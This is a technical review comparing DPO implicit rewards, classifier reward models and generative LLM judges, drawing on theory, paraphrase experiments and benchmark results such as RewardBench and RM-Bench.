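Raising the implicit reward of a response also makes the underlying language model more likely to write it. Writing a good answer is often harder than recognizing one, so learning an implicit reward might seem harder than training a classifier, which only has to judge. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conjectured that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the responses. They used this one-sentence conjecture to explain why a reward model's labels on new responses are useful for further training. Razin and colleagues see a hint of the same idea in *D2PO*.

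*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes a related argument about the language models that DPO and RLHF produce. On many tasks, the rule that separates good responses from bad ones may be simpler than the behaviour that produces good ones. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a model that writes routes has to choose the right turn in every cell. RLHF first learns a simple rule and then looks only for behaviour that is optimal under it, while DPO searches among all possible behaviours. In the paper's experiments on Reddit summaries, a classifier much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked the best of several about as well as a classifier of that model's size, which fits the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

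Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can recognise correct answers even if its language model can hardly ever write them. Their Theorem 1 concerns tasks where every response is either correct or incorrect. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), leave the others alone, and divide everything by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The implicit rewards of the resulting model are

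δ − β log Z(x) for a correct response and −β log Z(x) for an incorrect one.

Every correct response scores exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the judge ranks every pair correctly. Because Z(x) is greater than 1, the probability of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model would write one about once in seven billion, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

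The theorem shows that such a judge exists, but not that training will find it. Razin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes around a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large network. The prompts described random networks of 10 points, each with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The preferred response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the other listed them in an order that did not. Both judges started from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, and trained on 1,000 pairs.

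On 200 test pairs, the implicit reward scored 99.3% and the classifier 98.0%, averaged over three seeds. The difference is two or three pairs, so it is safest to treat them as equal. In each run, the implicit reward's language model then made one attempt to write a cycle for every training and test network, and no attempt succeeded. A success rate below about one in a thousand could have gone unnoticed, but that would still be far below 99.3%. Changing the size and density of the networks, the learning rate or β gave similar results.

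A model therefore does not have to learn to write correct answers before its implicit reward can recognise them. The experiment has little bearing on the argument about DPO and RLHF, which concerns how well the trained models write. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between writing and recognising correct answers may matter there.

### How one training step changes each reward

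The two judges compute their rewards differently, so the same training step has different effects on responses outside the training data. To work out these effects, it helps to divide a language model into two parts. The network reads a text and produces the hidden representation h. An output matrix U, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then converts h into probabilities for the next token:

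π(v | context) = exp(U_v · h) / Σ_w exp(U_w · h),

where U_v is the row for token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The classifier replaces this matrix with its single vector u. Razin and colleagues simplify the problem by holding the network fixed, so that training changes only u in the classifier and only U in the implicit reward.

Consider one gradient step with learning rate η on a prompt with preferred response A and other response B. The step changes the classifier's vector from u to

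u + ηg(h_A − h_B), with g = σ(r(B) − r(A)).

Here h_A and h_B are the hidden representations of the prompt followed by each response. The factor g is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong ordering, so a pair that it already ranks confidently has little effect. For any other response, with hidden representation h′, the reward changes by

ηg · h′ · (h_A − h_B).

The reward rises if h′ is more closely aligned with h_A than with h_B. The words of the new response affect its reward only through h′. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so the reward of a paraphrase of A should rise along with A's.

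The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities, and each of these depends on a particular token. To make token v more likely after some context, a gradient step adds a multiple of that context's h to row v. It also subtracts a multiple of h from every row, in proportion to the token's current probability. Other plausible tokens therefore lose the most. Repeating this for every token of A, and doing the reverse for every token of B, changes the reward of a new response by approximately

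ηgβ² [ Σ ρ_A · (h′_k · h_A,l) − Σ ρ_B · (h′_k · h_B,l) ].

Each sum covers every pairing of a position k in the new response with a position l in the training response. The vectors h′_k, h_A,l and h_B,l represent the text before those positions. The similarity of hidden representations still appears, but now a coefficient multiplies it:

ρ = m − p − q + s.

- m is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ.
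- p is the probability of the new response's token in the training response's context.
- q is the probability of the training response's token in the new response's context.
- s measures how far the two contexts agree about the next token. It is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the token's probability in one context times its probability in the other.

If the tokens match, ρ is positive and the term works as it does in the classifier. If they differ, ρ can be negative. This is most likely when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms.

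Suppose A says "yes" and B says "no" in the same context, where the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and "no" 0.2. The agreement s is then 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The table shows how the step affects a new response with each of these words in that context, leaving out the factors that all three share.

| Word in the new response | Effect of raising A | Effect of lowering B | Total |
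|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | +0.38 | +0.32 | +0.70 |
| "certainly" | −0.42 | +0.12 | −0.30 |
| "no" | −0.32 | −0.98 | −1.30 |

The reward for "certainly" has fallen even though the annotator preferred agreement. Raising A alone even lowers the reward for "certainly" more than the reward for "no", because "certainly" was the more likely of the two. In a classifier, the reward for "certainly" would rise if its hidden representation were closer to that of "yes" than to that of "no".

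Razin and colleagues also analyse the generative judge that reads a response and gives the probability of "Yes" as its score. This judge takes the response as input, so training does not shift probability between the response's words and their synonyms. The coefficient on similarity to A lies between 0 and 2. The coefficient on similarity to B lies between −2 and 1, so it can occasionally have the wrong sign. The judge should therefore cope with rewording about as well as a classifier, and its accuracy on the reworded UltraFeedback pairs is consistent with this.

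### Responses of a single token

The effect is easiest to prove when every response is one token long. Take any two tokens v and w as possible responses to a prompt x. Their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r(x, v) − r(x, w) = β(U_v − U_w) · h_x − β(U_v⁰ − U_w⁰) · h_x.

U⁰ is the reference model's output matrix. Training starts from U⁰, so the difference is initially zero for every pair of tokens.

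A training step on tokens A and B adds ηgβh_x to row A and subtracts the same amount from row B. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so the changes to all other rows cancel. A token that never appears as a training response therefore keeps its original row, however long training lasts. If neither v nor w appears, the two terms above remain equal and their difference stays at zero. The judge ties on every such pair and scores 50%, with half credit for ties. In the example above, "certainly" fell by 0.30, but an unseen word such as "nope" would fall by the same amount, so the judge would score the two words equally.

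This is the negative half of Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2, and it holds however well the hidden representations capture meaning. The other half is a guarantee for the classifier. Let u* be the shortest vector that puts the preferred response at least one point ahead in every training pair. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent turns the classifier's vector towards the direction of u*. After enough steps, the classifier correctly ranks at least every test pair that u* ranks correctly, even if both tokens are new. How many pairs that includes depends on the hidden representations. If they separate good from bad answers among new tokens in the same way as among familiar ones, the classifier will rank every test pair correctly. Otherwise, the guarantee may cover few test pairs. Both halves assume that each judge can fit the training pairs perfectly.

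Im and Li (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion about implicit rewards in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*. Under assumptions close to those of Theorem 2, they prove that an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training. In their analysis, the effect of one training example on another depends on how similar the two are in the model's representation and whether they share a preference. We can see this in the one-token case, where a step on prompt x increases A's lead over B on another prompt x′ by 2ηgβ²(h_x · h_x′). If the prompts are similar, training on x makes the judge better on x′ when they have the same right answer and worse when they have opposite answers.

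The two theorems are compatible, because an implicit reward can rank familiar answers correctly for new questions and still fail on new answers. Razin and colleagues consider new answers the more realistic case, and they are surely right about chat, where a judge rarely scores the same response twice. But a new chat response consists almost entirely of tokens that appeared somewhere in training, so the prediction of exactly 50% does not apply. The more general formula for one training step is a better guide.

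That formula describes only a single small step with the network held fixed. Training the network adds terms that depend on its architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues do not prove that these terms are harmless and rely instead on experiments in which they trained every parameter.

### A test with paraphrases

The most direct of these experiments used the Persona dataset, whose prompts ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". The responses that agreed were always preferred. For the test they wrote two new ways of agreeing, "My response would be certainly" and "My response would be absolutely", and two new ways of disagreeing, "I lean toward not really" and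 "I lean toward nope".

The table gives accuracies averaged over four language models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and three seeds.

| Responses | Prompts | Classifier | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original wording | Test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

The classifier and the implicit reward both judged every new prompt correctly when the wording was familiar, as Im and Li's result would suggest. With new wording, the classifier did just as well, but the implicit reward preferred the wrong answer almost every time, even on prompts it was trained on. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results. The generative judge, which answers "Yes" or "No", also made no mistakes with the new wording.

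The classifier's success fits the theory well. Razin and colleagues calculated u* from the starting models' hidden representations and found that it correctly ranked all of the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-following models and about 97% for the others. So the information the classifier needed was already in the representations before training.

The implicit reward scored 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Under the step formula, training can push a paraphrase in the wrong direction, but the particular sentences may have made the reversal unusually complete. Both new ways of agreeing begin with "My", as do two of the four original ways of disagreeing and none of the original ways of agreeing. Training would have made "My" less likely as an opening, which would have lowered the reward of both correct paraphrases. This would still be a failure caused by wording, but different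 openings might have produced a much less extreme score.

The experiment also has only two paraphrases on each side, so the extra prompts and seeds repeat the same few comparisons. On paraphrased UltraFeedback responses, a more realistic test, the implicit reward was less accurate than the classifier but still better than chance. Long paraphrases still share many common words with the training data, which may be why accuracy fell less. The Persona result is good evidence that dependence on wording can reverse a judge's choices, but a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

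### Other differences between the judges

The classifier uses the hidden representation only at the end of a response. The implicit reward also depends on the representations at earlier tokens, when the meaning is still incomplete, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Either difference could have made the implicit reward generalize worse.

To test whether using earlier hidden representations makes implicit rewards less robust to rewording, Razin and colleagues trained a classifier that averaged the hidden representations over the whole response. To test whether the reference model was the cause, they trained an implicit reward without one. They trained both judges on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If these explanations were right, the modified classifier should have become less robust and the modified implicit reward more robust, but neither changed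 enough to close the gap. The original and modified implicit rewards both remained less robust than either classifier on paraphrases and translations, and did as well or better on mathematics and code.

These checks cover one language model and one training set. Razin and colleagues add that earlier representations may still do harm on tasks where the last token can reverse the meaning of the response. The reference model may also matter on some data, as it seemed to on the Reddit summaries in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

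Dependence on wording would explain why classifiers do better on paraphrases and lose that advantage when the subject changes, but not why implicit rewards outperformed them on code. Razin and colleagues expect that other factors are involved and leave them to future work.

### Learning the value of unfinished responses

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, propose a different cause, which brings back part of the idea that writing is the harder task. A language model assigns probabilities one token at a time. To match the optimal model in the derivation of DPO, it must multiply the reference model's probability for each token by exp(q/β), then rescale. For the last token of a response, q is simply the reward. For an earlier token it is

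q = β log E[exp(q_next/β)],

where the average E runs over the tokens that the reference model might write next. This q measures how well an unfinished response is likely to turn out, given how the reference model tends to continue. It mixes the reward with the reference model's habits, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. A classifier scores only finished responses and never has to learn it.

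This does not contradict Theorem 1. The model constructed there is optimal for a reward of δ for correct answers and zero for all others, so it has the same token-by-token structure. Razin and colleagues show that a model can have a perfect implicit reward without being able to write correct answers, while Shi and colleagues study how much data it takes to learn a good implicit reward.

One explanation comes from an artificial task in which every response has two tokens. The first token is described by d features, but only k of them affect its contribution to the reward. A classifier can take advantage of this by looking for a solution that uses few features. The DPO model cannot, because its weights for the first token must also account for the value of the second, which can involve all d features. With n training pairs, the classifier's squared error in estimating reward differences can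 fall to the order of k log d / n. The DPO model's error is at least of the order of d / n once n is roughly d² or more.

If k is far smaller than d, this is a large advantage, but it may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Razin and colleagues object that the result needs unusual models and an estimation method tailored to the task, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is specific. The method with the low error limits the number of features directly, which is hard to do at scale. For a more practical method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of order √(k log d / n). That is no better than d / n when n is at least d², the only range where the lower bound for DPO applies. Developers normally use neither method to train classifiers.

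The advantage is also likely to be modest. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, k log d is about 1,700, so the classifier's error bound is lower by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants that the theory leaves unspecified. In a simpler model, where one set of features describes the whole response, both judges need the same amount of data.

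Their experiment is more informative for practice. They trained both judges from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. One task used labels for the better response, and the other used labels for the safer one. Both judges had the same training settings, and every trained model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. On both tasks, the classifier outperformed the implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

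This supports the idea that implicit rewards need more data than classifiers, which would help reconcile the two main comparisons on UltraFeedback. The reason could be the value of unfinished responses, but dependence on wording predicts the same pattern, because a larger training set contains more ways of saying the same thing. Separating the two causes would require varying the number of training pairs while keeping the range of wording fixed.

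## Generative judges and classifiers trained on the same preferences

When a classifier and a generative judge learn from the same preferences, neither is reliably more accurate in distribution. The generative judge is usually more accurate out of distribution, mainly because it does much better on mathematics. Part of that advantage exists before any preference training, because an ordinary chat model can already compare two answers fairly well. A classifier starts with an untrained head and has to learn to judge answers using only the preference pairs.

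In Razin and colleagues' comparison, judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first did about as well as classifiers on reworded chat responses. Most other comparisons use judges that reason before their verdict, so any difference from a classifier may come from the reasoning as well as from giving the verdict in words.

### A judge trained on its own reasoning

Mahan and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison. They trained a classifier, an answer-only judge, several reasoning judges and PairRM, a variant of the classifier that reads both responses together. They trained each from the same chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on either UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, or UltraInteract, which covers multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic.

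Their best reasoning judge learned from its own right and wrong verdicts, as follows.

1. Divide the training pairs into three equal parts.
2. Have the current model analyse each pair in the first part and give a verdict, sampling its text at random.
3. Compare each verdict with the annotator's label.
4. Match a text that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict on the same pair, and apply the DPO loss to the two texts, reasoning included.
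5. Repeat with the updated model on the next part.

The label shows only whether the verdict is right. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so many samples with poor reasoning count as successful. The failed samples seem essential for this reason. When Mahan and colleagues trained a judge only on its successful samples, it scored 67.4% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, about the same as the untrained model.

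Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, used nearly the same method to train a judge called Con-J and got the same result. They sampled eight judgments for each pair. Because all eight sometimes agreed, they also told the model which response to favour, once correctly and once incorrectly, and had it justify each choice. On creative writing, the untrained model scored 53.6%, training on correct judgments alone raised this to 54.6%, and the full method reached 72.4%. Ye and colleagues suggest that imitation fails because a model can learn the phrasing of correct judgments without learning when each applies. For example, "Answer 1 has errors, so answer 2 is better" and its reverse are each correct for some pairs.

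Mahan and colleagues trained all four models on UltraFeedback. In distribution, their best reasoning judge scored 73.9%, and the classifier, PairRM and the answer-only judge all scored between 73% and 74%. On *RewardBench*, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the answer-only judge scored 78.9%, while the classifier and PairRM scored lower. The reasoning judge's advantage was largest on safety, where it scored 91.0% and the next best model, PairRM, scored 81.8%.

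The gap was wider after training on UltraInteract. In distribution, the reasoning judge scored 90.2% and the classifier about 94%. On the reasoning category of *RewardBench*, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, the answer-only judge scored 70.8%, and the classifier scored below chance.

A judge that knew nothing about mathematics or code would score about 50%, so the classifier must have favoured some feature of the wrong answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a likely one in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. In the mathematics pairs of *RewardBench*, the correct solutions put the final answer in a typeset box and the incorrect ones put it under a heading. This formatting difference may also explain the strange swings Razin and colleagues saw on the same pairs, but nobody has checked whether it misled the UltraInteract classifier. The reasoning judge's resistance to such cues is useful,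 but its lead probably exaggerates the difference in mathematical ability.

### Accuracy in distribution

In a more recent comparison, classifiers clearly outperform generative judges in distribution. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, propose a hybrid of the two designs and train an ordinary classifier and a generative judge as baselines, so they had less reason than most to favour either baseline.

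Both baselines started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained on about 43,000 prompts from five datasets covering general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to mislead judges. Each prompt came with two to eight ranked responses. The classifier scored each response separately and learned from a version of the Bradley-Terry loss for rankings of any length. The generative judge read all the responses together, wrote its own criteria and an assessment of each response, and scored each from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewarded it when its ranking matched the labels.

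Lee and colleagues measured agreement with the labels by Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

The classifier averaged 0.718 over the five datasets and the generative judge 0.611, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Ignoring ties, the classifier put about 86% of pairs in the right order and the judge about 81%. The classifier scored higher on every dataset, by 0.063 on UltraFeedback and 0.171 on safety.

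To make superficial cues less useful, Lee and colleagues discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could rank most easily from simple features of the text before splitting the data into training and test sets. The classifier's lead over the generative judge is therefore unlikely to come only from features such as length. However, the generative judge may have been trained poorly. After training, it scored slightly below the untrained model on UltraFeedback (0.586 against 0.592) and on the science and code data (0.470 against 0.506), so a better training method might narrow the gap.

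Ye and colleagues found that a generative judge, Con-J, slightly outperformed a classifier. They trained both from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on private datasets with human labels: about 120,000 pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. Con-J scored 72.4% to the classifier's 69.4% on writing, 85.0% to 84.8% on mathematics and 70.1% to 69.4% on code. Only the difference on writing was statistically significant.

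The largest in-distribution lead for a generative judge over a classifier comes from a small training set. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons with written reasons. The best judge wrote long reasoning, typically over 1,000 tokens, and scored 81.5% on held-out pairs, compared with 75.6% for the classifier. These percentages are consistent with a test set of about 350 pairs, which would give each a standard error of about 2 points.

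Hong and colleagues attribute the classifier's result to the shortage of data. *PaTaRM* (2025), which presents another generative judge, also concludes that classifiers need large training sets. But the generative judge in *Think-RM* was trained on more than the labels. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged each pair ten times, and the generative judge was first trained to imitate the longest attempt that reached the right verdict. Hong and colleagues dropped the pairs that QwQ-32B never got right from the training data for both the judge and the classifier.

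Two simpler judges in the same study show how much such extra material can matter. One, trained on the annotators' written reasons, scored 81.0%. The other, trained on short explanations by QwQ-32B, scored 76.1%, about the same as the classifier. A written reason identifies which difference between two responses decided the preference, while the classifier has to infer this from many labels.

*GRAM* (2025) reports the same pattern that Lee and colleagues found on *RM-Bench*, with the classifier better in distribution and the generative judge better out of distribution. In contrast, *RRC* (2026) reports that the generative judge was much better at ranking responses when both were trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same labels. The evidence does not support a general rule for in-distribution accuracy. A developer with tens of thousands of labels and no written reasons for them has little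 reason to expect a generative judge to do better than a classifier on similar data.

### Mathematics and other unfamiliar subjects

*RM-Bench* is a better guide to out-of-distribution performance than *RewardBench*. In its chat pairs, one strong model wrote the good response, and the bad response is the same text with an error inserted, so both have the same author. Three of the studies report *RM-Bench* results by subject.

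In the third of these, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected about 40,000 comparisons from human annotators, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. They trained classifiers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and generative judges from a related model already trained to reason. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the judges trained on all of this data and of the judges from Lee and colleagues and Hong and colleagues.

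| Training data | Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-dataset mixture (Lee) | Classifier | 71.9 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 94.8 |
| Five-dataset mixture (Lee) | Generative | 75.0 | 90.9 | 66.4 | 93.1 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Hong) | Classifier | 61.1 | 59.5 | 53.9 | 88.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Hong) | Generative | 66.4 | 72.3 | 54.7 | 91.5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang) | Classifier | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 |
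| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang) | Generative | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 |

The generative judge leads on mathematics in every study, by 9 to 20 points. On code it leads by 9 points in one study and by about 1 in the others. On chat and safety the differences are small, and neither model leads consistently. In Lee and colleagues' study, the generative judge averages 81.3% and the classifier 75.7%, and mathematics accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that gap. A generative judge can work through a problem and compare its result with each answer, which would help much less with a request for advice.

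The generative judge's lead on mathematics doesn't extend to every task with checkable answers. On PPE Correctness, Lee and colleagues' classifier averaged 65.8% and the generative judge 64.0%. The generative judge led on MATH, by 85.6% to 76.1%, and slightly on the knowledge and science questions. But it scored 50.0% on code and 52.3% on instruction-following, where the classifier scored 59.5% and 64.1%. Many pairs of scores between 0 and 10 will tie, so the treatment of ties may also have affected these figures.

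Style may also affect generative judges less than classifiers. *RM-Bench* pairs a good response with a bad one in a different style. In easy pairs, the good response is longer or more elaborately formatted, and in hard pairs the bad one is. Lee and colleagues' classifier and generative judge scored about the same on easy pairs, at 86.7% and 86.2%, but on hard pairs the generative judge scored 75.9% and the classifier 61.6%.

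Ye and colleagues tested the same idea by putting a misleading cue into the training data. They had GPT-4o alter a chosen share of math pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In one version, GPT-4o made the correct answers more conversational and the incorrect ones more formal. In the other, it lengthened the correct answers by repeating their content in different words. The test pairs were either unaltered or had the cue reversed, so that a judge relying on it would choose the wrong answer.

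Con-J was more accurate than the classifier after this biased training. A version of Con-J that gave no reasons was much less accurate than the full version on the reversed pairs once the format cue appeared in more than about a fifth of the training pairs, or the length cue in more than about a third. Giving reasons made little difference on unaltered pairs. Each comparison held the labels and problems fixed, so this is better evidence about irrelevant cues than a comparison between public benchmarks, but the cues were artificial and the tests covered only mathematics.

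Suitable training data can protect a classifier just as well. When Wang and colleagues trained both judges only on their multilingual comparisons, the classifier scored 80.0% on the hard pairs of *RM-Bench* and the generative judge 75.1%. The classifier also led on chat, 86.2% to 77.2%. The generative judge still had the higher average, 84.2% against 82.4%, because of its scores on mathematics and code.

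### What the model could do before training

For a generative judge, the untrained model's score out of distribution is a better baseline than 50%. The next table compares this score with the trained judges' scores, in percent. The judges trained on UltraFeedback and UltraInteract are from Mahan and colleagues.

| Training data | Test | Untrained generative judge | Classifier | Trained generative judge |
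|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | *RewardBench* | 77.8 | below 78.9 | 81.9 |
| UltraInteract | *RewardBench*, reasoning | 76.6 | below 50 | 87.2 |
| Five-dataset mixture | *RM-Bench* | 77.8 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| Five-dataset mixture | PPE Correctness | 67.2 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | *RewardBench* | 71.0 | 78.1 | 86.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | *RM-Bench* | 63.8 | 68.3 | 75.1 |

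On both tests that Lee and colleagues used, the untrained model was more accurate than the classifier trained on 43,000 labelled prompts. Preference training raised the generative judge's accuracy by 3.5 points on *RM-Bench* but lowered it by 3.2 points on PPE Correctness, where it fell in all five subjects. Similarly, after Mahan and colleagues trained their judge on UltraInteract, its score on the non-reasoning categories of *RewardBench* fell from 78.0% to 75.0%.

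In the HelpSteer2-Preference results, by contrast, the classifier beat the untrained model by 7.1 points on *RewardBench* and 4.5 on *RM-Bench*, and the trained generative judge beat the classifier by still more. Inherited ability therefore can't explain the judge's lead. But most of the judge's improvement came from imitating QwQ-32B, and the classifier had no equivalent help from a stronger model. After imitation alone, before reinforcement learning, the judge scored 85.4% on *RewardBench* and 75.2% on *RM-Bench*.

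This matters for the claim that generative judges generalize better from preference data, because a judge can do well on an unfamiliar subject by using an ability it already had or copied from another model. It doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the more accurate judge.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows how much a generative judge's performance depends on the starting model. Wang and colleagues first tried to train their judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model they had used for the classifier. They then switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model derived from it and trained further on reasoning tasks. The table shows the results on *RM-Bench* and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding.

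| Judge trained on all the data | Starting model | *RM-Bench* | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Generative | Nemotron-Super-49B | 82.7 | 75.1 |

With the same starting model, the classifier scored higher than the generative judge by 6.0 points on RM-Bench and 15.5 on JudgeBench. Changing only the judge's starting model reversed the order. All the classifiers in the study started from the 70B model, so the study does not show whether a classifier would gain as much from a starting model trained on reasoning.

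The two judges trained on the same comparisons, but their supervision also differed. The classifier learned from preferences alone, whereas the generative judge's reward depended on predicting both the preference and a helpfulness rating for each response.

Wang et al. conclude that their method needs a model that already reasons before answering. This requirement is probably specific to their reinforcement learning method, since Mahan et al. and Ye et al. trained successful generative judges from ordinary chat models by applying DPO to right and wrong judgments.

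### Reading both responses, extra votes and single runs

Reading both responses together could give a generative judge an advantage unrelated to writing its verdict. Ye and colleagues tested this by training a second classifier that also read both responses together. It scored 69.2% on writing, 84.6% on mathematics and 69.6% on code, within 0.2 points of the ordinary classifier each time. PairRM, which also read both responses, did worse out of distribution, on *RewardBench*, than the answer-only judge trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Reading the responses together therefore seems to contribute little by itself.

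The comparison by Lee and colleagues is harder to interpret because the generative judge could receive up to eight responses, while the classifier received only one. When they gave a linear head the same text as the generative judge, including its reasoning, the head ranked responses much more accurately than the judge's written scores did. The written scores may therefore lose information that the reasoning contains, which motivated their hybrid.

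Extra votes account for part of the lead that Mahan and colleagues report. Their main figures for reasoning judges use the majority of 32 verdicts. In its last round of UltraFeedback training, the best reasoning judge scored 82.6% on *RewardBench* with 32 votes and 79.2% with one, about level with the answer-only judge's 78.9%. In distribution, it scored 72.1% with one vote, a point or two behind the classifier. After UltraInteract training, the judge's in-distribution accuracy was 90.2% with 32 votes and 85.6% with one, which doubles the classifier's lead to about 8 points. The figures above for Ye, Hong and Wang and their colleagues use one verdict per pair, so voting does not explain those results.

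The classifier in the Mahan comparison may also have been a weak baseline. It was trained at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate that Lin and colleagues chose after tuning classifiers on UltraFeedback. Its in-distribution accuracy of 73% to 74% is slightly below the 75.2% that Razin and colleagues averaged with only 2,000 training pairs, but the two groups built their test pairs differently, so this gap only suggests that the classifier was weak.

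Finally, chance differences between training runs could produce many of the smaller gaps. Lee and colleagues trained each judge once because reinforcement learning is expensive, and the other main studies also give a single score for each judge and setting. Accuracy varied enough between seeds in Lin and colleagues' experiments that another run might reverse Con-J's 3-point lead on creative writing or the classifier's 1.8-point lead on PPE Correctness. The significance test for Con-J does not rule this out, because it covers the choice of test pairs and not the randomness of training. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the lead on mathematics in *RM-Bench*, which is larger and recurs across three research groups, three training sets and models from 4 to 70 billion parameters.

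## What written reasoning adds to a generative judge

Written reasoning helps a generative judge most when one response contains an error that the judge can find by working through the problem. On questions of taste, it often adds little and sometimes lowers accuracy. The training method matters as much as the task. On one set of story comparisons, a judge gained less than a point from learning to imitate its own correct reasoning and 23 points from reinforcement learning.

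### Judges without preference training

The simplest test prompts an ordinary chat model to judge the same pairs with and without reasoning. Mahan and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reasoning raised accuracy from 52.25% to 67.75% on UltraFeedback and from 60.60% to 75.18% on *RewardBench*. (They also report 77.8% for the untrained reasoning judge on *RewardBench*, the figure in the earlier comparison with classifiers.)

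The reasoning judge's score is based on the majority vote of 32 verdicts. Voting added less than 4 points for the trained judge, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the 15-point gain.

A bigger concern is the weakness of the answer-only judge, which was barely above chance on UltraFeedback. The same model can do much better without reasoning if it gives its verdict in another form. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested it by having it either choose between two responses or score them from 1 to 9. The verdict was based on either the model's most likely answer or the probability-weighted average of its possible answers. In the reasoning version, the model wrote a brief explanation first. The table gives its accuracy on *RewardBench*, in percent.

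| Task | Verdict taken from | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the responses | Most likely answer | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| Choose between the responses | Average | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Score both in one prompt | Most likely answer | 71.7 | 75.2 |
| Score both in one prompt | Average | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| Score each separately | Most likely answer | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Score each separately | Average | 72.7 | 79.3 |

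Reasoning helps only when the model has to choose between the responses. The best result, 79.3%, comes from scoring each response separately without reasoning. This is higher than both figures Mahan and colleagues report for the untrained model with reasoning and 32 votes.

Averaging helps because it preserves slight preferences. When the model scored responses separately without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs. The preferred response had the higher average score in 69% of those pairs, whereas counting each tie as half correct would give 50%. This difference accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points that averaging adds.

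Written reasoning removes much of the information about how uncertain a judge is. Once a model has written an explanation that favours one response, it gives nearly all its probability to that verdict, even if it could easily have written the opposite explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread of the verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. When Llama chose between responses, reasoning cut the standard deviation from 0.318 to 0.215. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it fell from 0.065 to 0.002. Across four models and two benchmarks, judges that scored responses and averaged the scores did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

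These results apply to judges that write one brief explanation per verdict. Sampling many explanations and taking a vote restores some of the lost uncertainty. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens may also find errors that a short explanation misses.

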